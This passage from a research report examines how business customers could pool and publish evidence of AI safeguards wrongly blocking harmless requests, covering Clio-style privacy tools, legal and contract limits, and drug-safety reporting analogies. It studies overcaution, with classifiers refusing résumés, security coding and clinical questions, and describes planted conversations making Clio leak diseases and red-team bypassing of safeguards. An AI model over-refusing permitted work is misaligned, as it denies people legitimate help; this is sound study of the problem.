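Anthropic's Clio uses a model to describe each conversation without personal details, then groups similar descriptions and discards groups with too few conversations or accounts. A model names each remaining group, and a final check removes any whose summary still contains private information. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested the system on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. They also audited 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

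Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's own classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each group with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the researchers found wrongful flags on résumés, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They also found misses, including translations of sexually explicit text.

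A pool could copy this comparison, but Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct, so they could not have found a mistake that the model and the classifiers shared. For safety work, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum group size and final privacy check, and lets only a few authorized staff see the results. A pool that published its results would have to keep the minimum size and the privacy check, and so would lose the smallest groups.

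In spring 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design studies with the system, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Mistakes were hard to catch because a badly worded question could sort conversations into misleading categories, and nobody could read the originals to check. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question for this reason, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

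The appendix also warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will do so even when there isn't one. If customers pooling their results asked a model why each block was a mistake, they would get explanations for the correct blocks too. The question has to let the model answer that the block was right. The pilot can't provide the missing figures on business use, because it left out Team, Enterprise and API customers.

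Clio relies on models following instructions to protect privacy, with no mathematical guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested a local copy by adding synthetic medical conversations to real public ones and planting others designed to make Clio leak. Knowing only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the disease in 39% of cases when Clio ran on Claude models, compared with 22% by guessing from the same facts. In a further test, Clio's privacy check flagged none of the 163 summaries from which they had confidently extracted a disease. Larger samples were safer, but with 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, they could still extract the disease in 2% of cases.

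Anthropic considers such an attack on its own system impractical. It announces a study's dates only afterwards, and planted conversations would have to be picked in a random sample of very heavy traffic. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and failed. A pool of customers' results would have less of this protection, because the customers would know the dates and topics in advance and their logs would be much smaller.

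Differential privacy protects privacy better but loses detail. Liu and colleagues' system, Urania, groups conversations and describes each group with keywords, adding noise as it does so. When they moved from the weakest privacy setting to the strongest, the share of topics it covered fell from 72% to 8%, and the number of groups from about 3,700 to 300. They couldn't tell which topics had disappeared, which is a serious drawback for a study where a rare topic like virology may account for most of the errors. Urania's guarantee covers only a single conversation, so someone with many conversations gets less protection. Even so, when Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on Urania with a weak privacy setting (ε = 25), only 48% of the diseases they extracted with Claude models were correct, compared with 100% on Clio.

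*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) proposes a design that suits a pool better than Clio does. The analysts write the list of topics before they process any private data. The system then limits how much each user can contribute and adds noise to the topic totals. A common list lets the pool compare two hospitals directly, whereas Clio's groups might not match if it sorted each hospital's logs separately.

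### Why one pooled average misleads

The bank, the hospital and the virology laboratory have very different error rates.

| | Harmless requests | Wrongly blocked | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Hospital | 100,000 | 500 | 0.5% |
| Virology laboratory | 2,000 | 800 | 40% |
| Pool | 1,102,000 | 1,400 | 0.13% |

The pooled rate of 0.13% is about 13 times the bank's rate, and the laboratory's rate is more than 300 times the pooled rate. If the bank left the pool, the pooled rate would rise to 1.3% without any change in the safeguards. Even if a better classifier halved all three customers' rates, the pooled rate would rise to 0.21% if four more laboratories like the first one joined.

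A model's fallback rate depends on the mix of questions it is given. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports an 8% fallback rate for Fable 5 on an index that combines ten tests. Most of the fallbacks were on science questions, so an index with a larger share of science questions would probably have produced a higher rate for the same model.

The pool needs common topic categories, which customers must apply to allowed requests as well as blocked ones. A shared program that each customer runs on its own computers would probably sort requests more consistently than each customer's staff would. The pool can then publish a rate for each topic, along with the number of customers behind it and the range of their rates. If three laboratories of equal size had rates of 5%, 40% and 75%, their average of 40% would be a poor estimate of a fourth laboratory's rate.

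Anyone who needs a single figure can weight the topic rates by each topic's share of known usage. Suppose an AI company's records show that 98.9% of harmless requests are general business work, 1% are clinical and 0.1% are virology. If the three customers are typical of their fields, the weighted rate is:

0.989 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 0.5% + 0.001 × 40% ≈ 0.055%

This figure no longer depends on how many banks or laboratories joined, but it depends heavily on the weight for virology. If virology made up 0.2% of requests, the rate would be about 0.095%. The weights also have to describe the kind of users in the pool. The 2024 Clio results and the 2026 pilot cover consumer accounts, so a pool of businesses would need figures on business traffic from an AI company or a cloud provider.

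### False and duplicate reports

Customers may send false counts by accident or because they want a particular result, and hiding the counts makes this harder to notice. If the laboratory reported 8,000 wrongful blocks out of 2,000 requests, anyone who saw the form would spot the mistake. In secure aggregation, the servers can catch it only if the pool has written a rule against it, such as that blocks can't exceed requests. Prio's proofs can enforce such rules, but they can't stop the laboratory from reporting 400 or 1,000 wrongful blocks when it had 800.

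Server operators could also cheat. *Distributed HDMM* (2025) describes a design that combines secure aggregation with differential privacy. The design keeps honest participants' numbers confidential even if the server is corrupt, but it can't guarantee a correct result.

One company could also join under several names, which would distort the result and could expose other members. If the pool publishes a topic only when at least ten customers contribute, someone who controls nine of them can subtract their counts from the total and learn the tenth customer's count. Cheu and colleagues warn that fabricated inputs can defeat minimum group sizes in this way. Differential privacy would still protect the tenth customer, but only with enough noise to hide a whole company's contribution. Unlike a system for millions of phones, a pool of businesses can check each member's company registration and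 its account with the AI company before letting it in.

Honest members can also report the same block twice. A hospital that uses Claude through a software vendor might count a block that the vendor also counts. Geoghegan and colleagues' draft protects against replayed reports, but these are two different reports of one event, and nobody can compare them once the members have split their counts into shares. The pool could allow only the organization whose staff wrote the request to report the block. In a sealed environment, the program could instead compare request IDs and drop repeats before releasing any totals.

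Someone has to look at the logs to find invented counts. When each customer submits its counts, it could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of the counts and the log behind them, which would reveal any later changes. An auditor could then visit a few randomly chosen customers and compare their counts with their logs on site. If 5 of 50 customers had sent false counts and the auditor visited 10, the auditor would have about a 69% chance of catching at least one. The fingerprint wouldn't help if a customer had left requests out of the log from the start.

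### Gateways that already see many customers' traffic

A model gateway such as OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Because requests and answers pass through it, a gateway could count blocks by model and date without waiting for customers to set up their own logs. It could also compare how different companies' safeguards respond to similar work. If the gateway automatically sends a blocked request to another model, it may have the only record of the block outside the AI company.

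The gateway OpenRouter publishes rankings of models by the number of tokens they process. These rankings help show which models developers use, but not how often safeguards block requests. To make block rates useful, a gateway would have to publish the number of requests and blocks for each topic, and count fallbacks separately. If a customer doesn't allow the gateway to store conversations, it would have to assign the topic as each request passes through and keep only the label.

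A gateway's operator usually can't tell whether a question about growing a virus came from a vaccine company, so it can publish block rates but not false-positive rates. To estimate those, it could ask customers to judge a random sample of their own blocked requests and send back only the verdicts. The gateway's figures would reflect its mix of customers, which may include many software developers and few hospitals, so they would need to be broken down by topic, like any other pool's. If some of those customers also reported to a pool directly, the pool would have to leave their requests out of the gateway's totals to avoid counting them twice.

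## What do privacy law and contracts let customers share?

Before a customer sends anything to a pool, it has to check what the law and its contracts allow. In one invented case, a doctor at a hospital in Hamburg asks a model about a 52-year-old man from a small village who swallowed a pesticide three hours earlier, and a classifier blocks the question. In another, a lawyer at an American firm who is defending an accused hacker asks what a piece of code does and is also blocked. The hospital and the law firm each want to report a mistake. They could share the full text, a label for each request ("toxicology, blocked, harmless") or only a count.

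### A patient's details under EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to use personal data. Here the controller is the hospital. The AI company is normally its processor, which handles the data on the hospital's instructions, but it becomes a controller when it uses the data for its own purposes. A pool that received the text and decided what to study would also be a controller, with its own duties to the patient.

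Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6. A private hospital might rely on its legitimate interest in having tools that work, and a public one on its public task. Health data also need an exception under Article 9, such as the one for scientific research, which must have a basis in EU or national law. The hospital collected the details to treat the man, so any later use must be compatible with that purpose. Article 5 treats research and statistics as compatible if the hospital takes precautions, such as replacing names with codes.

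The GDPR also allows the use of only as much personal data as the purpose requires. The hospital can fairly easily justify letting its own toxicologists read the text, because they need it to judge whether the block was a mistake. It would be much harder to justify sending the text to an outside body that needs only their verdict.

The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, but data count as anonymous only if no means reasonably likely to be used could identify the person. A village, an age and an unusual poison might be enough to identify someone. Coded data are harder to classify. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered comments that a bank-resolution agency had passed to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. It held that such data can be personal for the sender but not for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. The sender must still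 inform people of who will receive their data.

A request ID is a code of this kind. A row of labels with an ID might be anonymous to a pool, but the AI company could use the ID to look up the conversation for as long as the company stored it. Removing the IDs solves this, but the pool then can't use them to find duplicate reports.

### The same request in the United States

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A hospital needs a contract called a business associate agreement before it sends such data to an AI company. Anthropic offers one for its API with the HIPAA settings switched on. For Claude Code used with an API key, the agreement applies only if the customer also has zero data retention. Section 5.4 of OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement bars patient data unless the customer has signed a healthcare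 addendum. Sharing the raw text with a pool would need a separate legal basis, such as the patient's authorization.

HIPAA stops applying once the hospital has de-identified the data. One of the two ways to do this is the "safe harbor" method, in which the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, record numbers and every part of a date except the year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient. The hospital would have to remove the village but could keep the dose, the man's age and "three hours earlier", which is probably enough for an outside toxicologist to judge whether the block was correct. Software that removes names would miss a phrase like "the mayor's brother", so someone should also read the text.

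The date rule is a bigger problem for an audit. Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards in June and again in August 2026, and a record that gives only the year can't show which version acted. Under the other method, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical knowledge concludes and documents that the risk of identification is very small. This method is more flexible and might allow the month to stay. HIPAA also permits a "limited data set", which keeps dates and towns, for research under a signed agreement, but the data set remains protected health information.

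Counts carry much less risk, unless they are very small. The agency that runs Medicare, the US health program for older people, bars researchers from publishing counts of 1 to 10 from its data, and a pool could adopt the same rule. A virology group's total of 12 blocks a month would be just large enough to publish, but if the pool split it into harmless and harmful blocks, at least one of the two counts would probably be too small.

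### Clients, employees and trade secrets

In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of court, and showing them to an outsider can end it. A lawyer may bring in a malware analyst to help advise the client without losing the privilege. But judging whether a classifier blocked a request by mistake doesn't help advise the client, so a law firm would be safer having its own lawyers do it or asking for the client's consent.

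Lawyers also have a wider duty of confidentiality, which covers nearly everything about a case. The American Bar Association's commentary on its model rules lets them discuss a hypothetical if the listener is not reasonably likely to identify the client or the situation. The firm could rewrite its blocked request as a hypothetical. The new wording might not trigger the classifier, though, so the firm should present it as an illustration, not as the original request.

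A log also shows which employees had requests blocked and what they asked. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his messages, because the national courts had not properly checked, among other things, whether the employer had warned him about the monitoring. In Germany, works councils have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff.

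The AI companies make the customer responsible for informing employees. OpenAI's *Service Terms* require businesses to get the consents needed for administrators to open content and logs in ChatGPT Enterprise. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer must tell users of the Team and Enterprise plans that they are on an administered service. An employer should also promise not to use the audit to discipline staff, who may otherwise avoid making the requests that the employer needs to count.

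Trade secrets keep their legal protection only while the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. If a blocked request contains a trade secret, a vaccine company can show it to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, but can't publish it without losing that protection. If the secret belongs to a client, the company's contract with that client may forbid showing the request even to the auditor.

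| What the request contains | Full text | Label for each request | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's details | Seldom, unless de-identified | Usually, without IDs or exact dates | Yes, above a minimum size |
| A client's legal matter | With the client's consent | If nobody could recognize the case | Yes, with the same caution |
| An employee's activity | Inside the company, after notice | With codes in place of names | Yes, for groups that aren't too small |
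| A trade secret | Under a confidentiality agreement | If the topics are broad | Yes, unless the volume reveals a project |

### Publishing results under the companies' terms

A customer that has satisfied privacy law still has to check its contract with the AI company. Section B of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* lets customers keep their rights in what they send and gives them ownership of the answers. Section E.1 classes both as the customer's confidential information, so the customer doesn't need Anthropic's consent to disclose them. No clause restricts benchmarking or publishing test results. An older version of the terms barred public statements about a customer's use without permission. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates the current version to 17 June 2025 and records no change up to 21 October 2026.

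It is less clear whether customers may publish what Anthropic produces about a request. A stop reason arrives with the answer and is probably part of it. A Safety Case, the report that Anthropic's monitoring sends to a customer's security team, isn't an answer. It might be confidential under Section E.1, which also covers information that a party "would reasonably understand to be confidential". A customer that wants to publish how many of its Safety Cases were false alarms should ask Anthropic first.

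Section 4.1 of the May 2025 agreement gives OpenAI's customers similar ownership, but section 10 forbids either side from making any public statement about their relationship without written permission. Read literally, this stops a hospital from writing that OpenAI's filter blocked 2% of its questions, because that would reveal that the hospital is a customer. Yet OpenAI welcomes research publications about the API in its *Sharing & publication policy*, which is undated but old enough to mention GPT-3. A pool with no OpenAI contract of its own could publish totals without naming its members. A hospital that wants to publish under its own name should get written permission and check which wording it agreed to, since ConductAtlas (2026) shows a newer version of the agreement in effect from 1 January 2026.

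Google is stricter about products it hasn't fully released. An archived April 2026 copy of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bars customers from disclosing a model's output to third parties. It exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, when customers use them through Google's enterprise API. A customer using an unlisted preview model could count blocks but couldn't show the model's answers to outside experts.

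AWS, the cloud reseller, has the most awkward terms for an audit. It allows "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" of its services, according to the clause reproduced by ConductAtlas, but anyone who discloses one must include everything needed to replicate it and give AWS the same information. Customers must also let AWS test their products and publish the results. ConductAtlas gives the date of these service terms as 13 October 2026.

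The information needed to replicate a study of real traffic could include the conversations themselves, which the hospital can't publish. The word "evaluations" is broad and may cover counting blocks in ordinary use, though one could argue that such counting is not a benchmark. The hospital could ask AWS to confirm in writing that its method and counts are enough information. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* adds that the model's seller may have its own licence terms, so the hospital may have two contracts to satisfy.

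### Probing the safeguards

Counting blocks in a log is ordinary use of the service, but deliberately testing the safeguards may not be. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. It also bans intentionally bypassing guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic" and gives jailbreaking as an example. The ban also covers customers who use Claude through a cloud provider. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* lists 12 November 2026 as the effective date of the version with these rules.

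Rewording a blocked question falls in between. Anthropic tells users of its apps to edit a blocked message and try again, so a doctor who does this is following instructions. A researcher who has software reword a harmful request hundreds of times until one gets through is doing what the ban describes. Okonkwo and colleagues' plainer versions of 1,115 harmless diagnosis questions look much closer to the doctor's case.

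Section 3.3(h) of OpenAI's May 2025 agreement similarly forbids customers to bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations". A customer that breaks this rule loses its usual protection against claims for indirect losses (section 14.1), although total damages normally stay capped at a year's fees. Developers who use Google's Gemini API must accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, which also forbid attempts to get around the API's safety features.

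Automated testing is less of a problem, because APIs are meant to be called by software. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) restrict automated access to its apps, except through an API key. A customer can therefore send the same harmless questions every day to see whether a classifier has changed. But if the institute used the model's logged answers to train a classifier to look for misses, it would need permission, because Anthropic bans unauthorized training with outputs.

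A customer can follow all these rules and still lose access. Section I.2.a of Anthropic's commercial terms allows the company to end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, and the terms make no exception for a customer that has published embarrassing figures.

### When software makers banned benchmarks

In 1983, David DeWitt and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin published speed tests of several database systems, and Oracle's did badly. Oracle then changed its licence to ban customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies copied the ban. Programmers still call such terms DeWitt clauses.

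In 2002 New York's attorney general challenged a similar clause used by Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software. The clause barred customers from publishing reviews or benchmark results without the company's consent, and the company had objected to a magazine's review of one of its products. In 2003 a New York court ordered the company to stop using the clause. The court found the wording deceptive because customers could think that "rules and regulations" outside the contract prohibited reviews. It did not decide that every ban on benchmarks was void.

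The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop people from reviewing a product or assessing its performance. But it protects reviews by individuals, so a hospital or a security firm might not be able to rely on it.

Public pressure has removed some bans on publishing benchmarks faster than the courts did. In August 2018 Intel released a security update for its processors under a licence that forbade publishing benchmarks, at a time when customers wanted to know how much the update slowed their machines. Intel dropped the term within days of the first complaints. The database company Databricks removed its own DeWitt clause in 2021. The milder AWS clause permits testing under conditions that suit a speed test with public code much better than a study of confidential conversations.

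### Facebook and the NYU Ad Observatory

Researchers have already lost access to Facebook over data that its users chose to share. In 2020, Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and colleagues at New York University (NYU) released a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the ads that Facebook showed to thousands of volunteers, along with Facebook's explanation of why they saw each one. The team published its findings on a website called the Ad Observatory so that journalists could study how political campaigns chose their audiences.

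In October 2020, Facebook told the researchers to stop. On 3 August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to Facebook's own tools for studying ads. Facebook argued that the extension broke its terms by collecting data automatically, and that it collected information about people who had never installed it. Facebook also cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

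The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were public, and that the extension did not collect the volunteers' names or friend lists. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the code and supported them. Two days after the suspension, an FTC official wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not stop it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook kept the accounts closed, and Edelson was still locked out when she testified to Congress that September.

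The extension kept working because it ran in the volunteers' browsers. A customer's log would survive too, since the AI company can close the account but can't delete records that the customer stores. Customers also have a better legal position than Facebook's volunteers did, because their contracts give them rights in the requests and answers. But the complaint about people who never agreed would be much more serious for a hospital's log, which holds information about many patients who don't know it exists. A pool largely avoids this objection if it collects only counts.

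The EU's Digital Services Act has since given vetted researchers a right to some data from very large online platforms and search engines. It was not written for businesses that use a model through an API.

### Protection for good-faith testing

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre write in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. Their paper with colleagues, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), proposes two kinds of protection. In a legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts for such work, or lets an independent body decide who qualifies. The technical safe harbor matters more to most customers, because a software firm that loses its API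 access may have to stop work the same day.

AI companies have reasons to be careful. An attacker can claim to be a researcher, and a company often can't tell from the text of a request whether the claim is true. A company that had promised not to suspend researchers might hesitate during a real attack. Publication can also spread a working bypass. For papers on security or misuse, OpenAI reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users", and it asks researchers to report safety problems to it immediately. Registering testers in advance and agreeing on a delay before publication would address most of these concerns, but the company would have to pay people to check who the testers are.

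Governments have so far offered researchers partial protection. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, according to CyberScoop. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on AI trustworthiness from copyright law's ban on bypassing technical protections.

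In January, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programs, announced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, standard wording that companies can use to authorize tests of their AI systems. It includes research on AI safety and unintended outputs, which rules written for security flaws may not cover. It protects researchers only when they test the systems of companies that have adopted it.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent external evaluators who meet certain conditions, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed. But the promise covers evaluators who study a model's most serious risks, so a hospital that counts blocked questions about poisons probably couldn't rely on it.

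Anthropic also runs verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences, which adjust safeguards for approved customers so they can do their ordinary work. The programs don't authorize attacks on the safeguards, so an institute that wants to plant 200 harmful requests still needs its own letter from the company. The letter should name the accounts, dates and subjects, and promise that the tests won't lead to a suspension. It should also state when the institute may publish, because a company could agree to the tests and still treat the results as confidential.

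## What does the reporting of drug and device harms teach?

For more than sixty years, medical regulators have collected evidence of harm from people outside the manufacturers. Doctors, patients and hospitals report suspected harm from drugs and devices. More recently, regulators have also begun to query the records that hospitals and insurers routinely keep. AI customers could copy either method. Reports are easy to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for, but only routine records contain the totals needed to calculate a rate.

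### Reports from doctors, patients and hospitals

Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Doctors reported suspected side effects on yellow cards, and patients can now report them online too. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long kept drug reports in a database called FAERS and medical device reports in another called MAUDE. The FDA says it processed about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost $37 million a year to run. In 2026 it began merging them into one system, AEMS, which publishes reports as they come in. MAUDE was due to move by the end of May, but The Capitol Forum was still using it in July for its *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026).

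Hospitals that use infusion pumps are in much the same position as businesses that use AI models. Both see a product they didn't build fail in real use, and they know the circumstances. US rules require hospitals to report some device failures, as FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out.

| What happened | Whom the hospital must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A device may have contributed to a death | The FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
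| A device may have contributed to a serious injury | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| A device malfunctioned but hurt nobody | Nobody, though the hospital can tell the FDA voluntarily | None |

Hospitals also send the FDA a yearly summary of their reports on deaths and serious injuries. Unlike hospitals, manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Most wrongful blocks would belong in the bottom row of the table.

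### What the audits found

In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report device harms because voluntary reporting had failed. Its auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO) had found in 1986 that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA, and that more serious problems were less likely to reach it.

GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that reports rose sharply after the law changed, but that manufacturers sent in 91% of them. GAO compared the deaths reported by manufacturers with those reported by hospitals and nursing homes, and found about 5,000 between 1992 and 1995 that the facilities had not reported, although the law may have required them to. GAO could find this gap only because both sides had to report the same events. An AI company and its customers could run a similar check by comparing their counts of blocks for the same accounts and dates.

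The FDA also struggled to read all the reports it received. To keep up with reports of deaths and serious injuries, it left almost 50,000 malfunction reports waiting for nearly two years. Hospitals told GAO that they didn't know how the agency used their reports, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to send more.

Later audits found similar problems. HealthLeaders Media's *FDA Review of Adverse Events Caused By Medical Devices Is Inadequate* (2009) describes a review in which the health department's inspector general found that 39% of the reports hospitals and nursing homes sent to the FDA in 2007 were late. The agency rarely did anything about late reports, and its analysts read fewer than a third of all reports within 30 days. The review did not estimate how many events went unreported, according to Health Imaging's *OIG asserts FDA's CDRH is not efficient*.

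In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting 17 hospitals. According to KFF Health News' *FDA Faults 12 Hospitals For Failing To Disclose Injuries, Deaths*, 12 had failed to report deaths or injuries promptly. Massachusetts General Hospital took 10 months to report one death and 18 months to report another. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the FDA's device center, said that hospital staff often didn't know the rules or had no training in them. The agency published the violations but planned no further action against the hospitals.

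According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FDA working to enforce medical device adverse event reporting in hospitals* (2016), the FDA picked hospitals with known safety problems and hospitals that had not reported an event the FDA had heard about from someone else. Twelve out of 17 is therefore not an estimate for hospitals in general.

Late reports can have an innocent cause. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025) describes research in which three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of late reports. Becton Dickinson, a device maker in the study, said it found the events by reviewing 2 million old service records. An AI customer that searched a year of old logs would similarly report many old cases at once, so a report needs both the date of the block and the date someone noticed it.

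The FDA couldn't train or check all of the some 50,000 to 60,000 facilities it had to oversee, so in 2002 it launched MedSun, a network of facilities that report through a secure website and work with the agency on what they find. MedSun has over 300 clinical facilities (FDA, 2026). A network of a few dozen trained AI customers would probably produce better evidence than requiring every business that uses a model to report, because the organizers could teach members the definitions, check their logs and tell them what came of their reports.

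### How much goes unreported

Researchers estimate how many side effects never reach a regulator by searching intensively for them in one group of patients and then checking how many appear in the official database. In *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of side effects had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

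Serious side effects were reported only somewhat more often. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, a median of 85% went unreported. In hospital studies that looked at more serious reactions, the median was still 95%.

Multiplying the number of reports to correct for under-reporting gives an unreliable estimate of wrongful blocks. If 94% of wrongful blocks went unreported, 60 reports would represent 1,000 blocks, but at 82% they would represent about 330, and at 98% they would represent 3,000. The range from 82% to 98% covers only the middle half of the studies, and nobody has measured the rate for AI safeguards.

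Newer work has not replaced the 2006 estimate. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, published in 2026, still cites it and says the true extent of under-reporting is unknown and may differ from drug to drug. Such differences would be most misleading in comparisons. If the users of one AI model reported 10% of wrongful blocks and the users of another reported 2%, the first model would receive five times as many reports for the same number of wrongful blocks.

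Doctors, nurses and pharmacists underreport adverse drug reactions partly because of what they know and believe about reporting. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that found a strong link between underreporting and this knowledge and these beliefs. The reports that do arrive often lack details. *Completeness of spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions in 4 databases* gives an overall completeness of 30% for FAERS, 40% for the UK database and 51% for Denmark's. These figures differ partly because the databases collect different information.

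### What publicity does to the numbers

In 2017 New Zealand's drug-buying agency switched 45,000 patients to a new generic version of venlafaxine, an antidepressant. Newspapers ran three stories about patients who felt worse on it, and the country's largest television news program later broadcast four. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the side-effect reports that reached the national database.

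| Period | Average reports per month |
|---|---|
| Five months before any coverage | 6 |
| Newspaper stories | 25.5 |
| Television stories | 79 |

After the television stories, reports fell back to a level not significantly different from the starting level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month.

MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a side effect feel it or blame the drug for a symptom they would have had anyway. It's impossible to rule out from the database alone that some patients had already been suffering and only then learned where to report it. Either way, the jump from 6 to 79 doesn't mean the drug became 13 times as harmful.

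Official warnings can have a similar effect. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* cites French data in which reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, more than doubled in the two years after a 2001 warning. Doctors may simply have learned to recognize it.

The nocebo effect can't inflate a customer's count of blocks, because expecting a block doesn't put a stop reason in the log. But curiosity can inflate it. After the press reported that the word "cancer" triggered blocks in Fable 5, some people presumably typed it in to see what would happen, and each test could have added a real block to a customer's log.

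### Signals without rates

A count of users' complaints can't give a safeguard's error rate, and reports of drug harms have the same limit. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, notes that FAERS, the FDA's database of such reports, can't show how common a side effect is because it has no reliable figure for how many people took the drug.

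Regulators can still search the reports for patterns. One common tool is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares how large a share of the reports one problem takes up for one product and for all the others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, give the formula:

ratio = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

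Suppose a public website has collected 1,000 reports of wrongful blocks, 100 of them about one model.

| | Biology | Other subjects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model | a = 30 | b = 70 | 100 |
| All other models | c = 50 | d = 850 | 900 |

Biology makes up 30% of the reports on this model and 5.6% of those on the others, a ratio of 5.4. Under a widely used rule, a combination is worth investigating if there are at least three reports, the ratio is at least 2 and the chi-square statistic, which measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, is at least 4. Here chi-square is about 70, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

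The result shows that biology makes up an unusually large share of complaints about this model, but the model's classifiers may not block biology unusually often. Suppose every model wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, whatever the subject, and users report one in ten of those blocks.

| | Harmless requests | Wrongful blocks | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model, biology | 300,000 | 300 | 30 |
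| This model, other subjects | 700,000 | 700 | 70 |
| Other models, biology | 500,000 | 500 | 50 |
| Other models, other subjects | 8,500,000 | 8,500 | 850 |

The reports and the ratio of 5.4 are the same as before, but all the classifiers are equally strict. The ratio reflects only the model's popularity with biologists.

The ratio can also miss a real problem. If the model's classifiers became ten times as strict on every subject, the model would have 300 biology reports out of 1,000, and the ratio would still be 5.4. If instead a faulty update caused 200 extra reports about coding, biology's share of the model's reports would fall from 30% to 10%. The ratio would drop to 1.8, below the usual threshold, even though biologists were no better off.

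Cutroneo and colleagues complain that many published studies treat such ratios as measures of risk, or use them to rank drugs by safety. They recommend using the ratio as a first screen, then having someone with clinical knowledge read the reports behind it. For the invented model, that would mean checking the 30 biology reports for anything they share, such as an agent program or a phrase in its instructions, and then asking a few laboratories for their block rates.

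Reading the reports also has limits, because readers can misjudge what caused a harm. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide in which investigators who didn't know which patients had received the drug judged that the treatment had caused five deaths. Three of those patients had been on the placebo. AI customers have an easier task because a stop reason can show directly that a classifier acted, but they still have to decide whether it should have.

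### Sentinel sends the question to the data

In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to monitor drugs actively instead of waiting for reports, and the FDA built Sentinel to do this. Most of Sentinel's records are insurance claims, which list the drugs a patient collected and the treatment that followed, so they also include people who took a drug and came to no harm.

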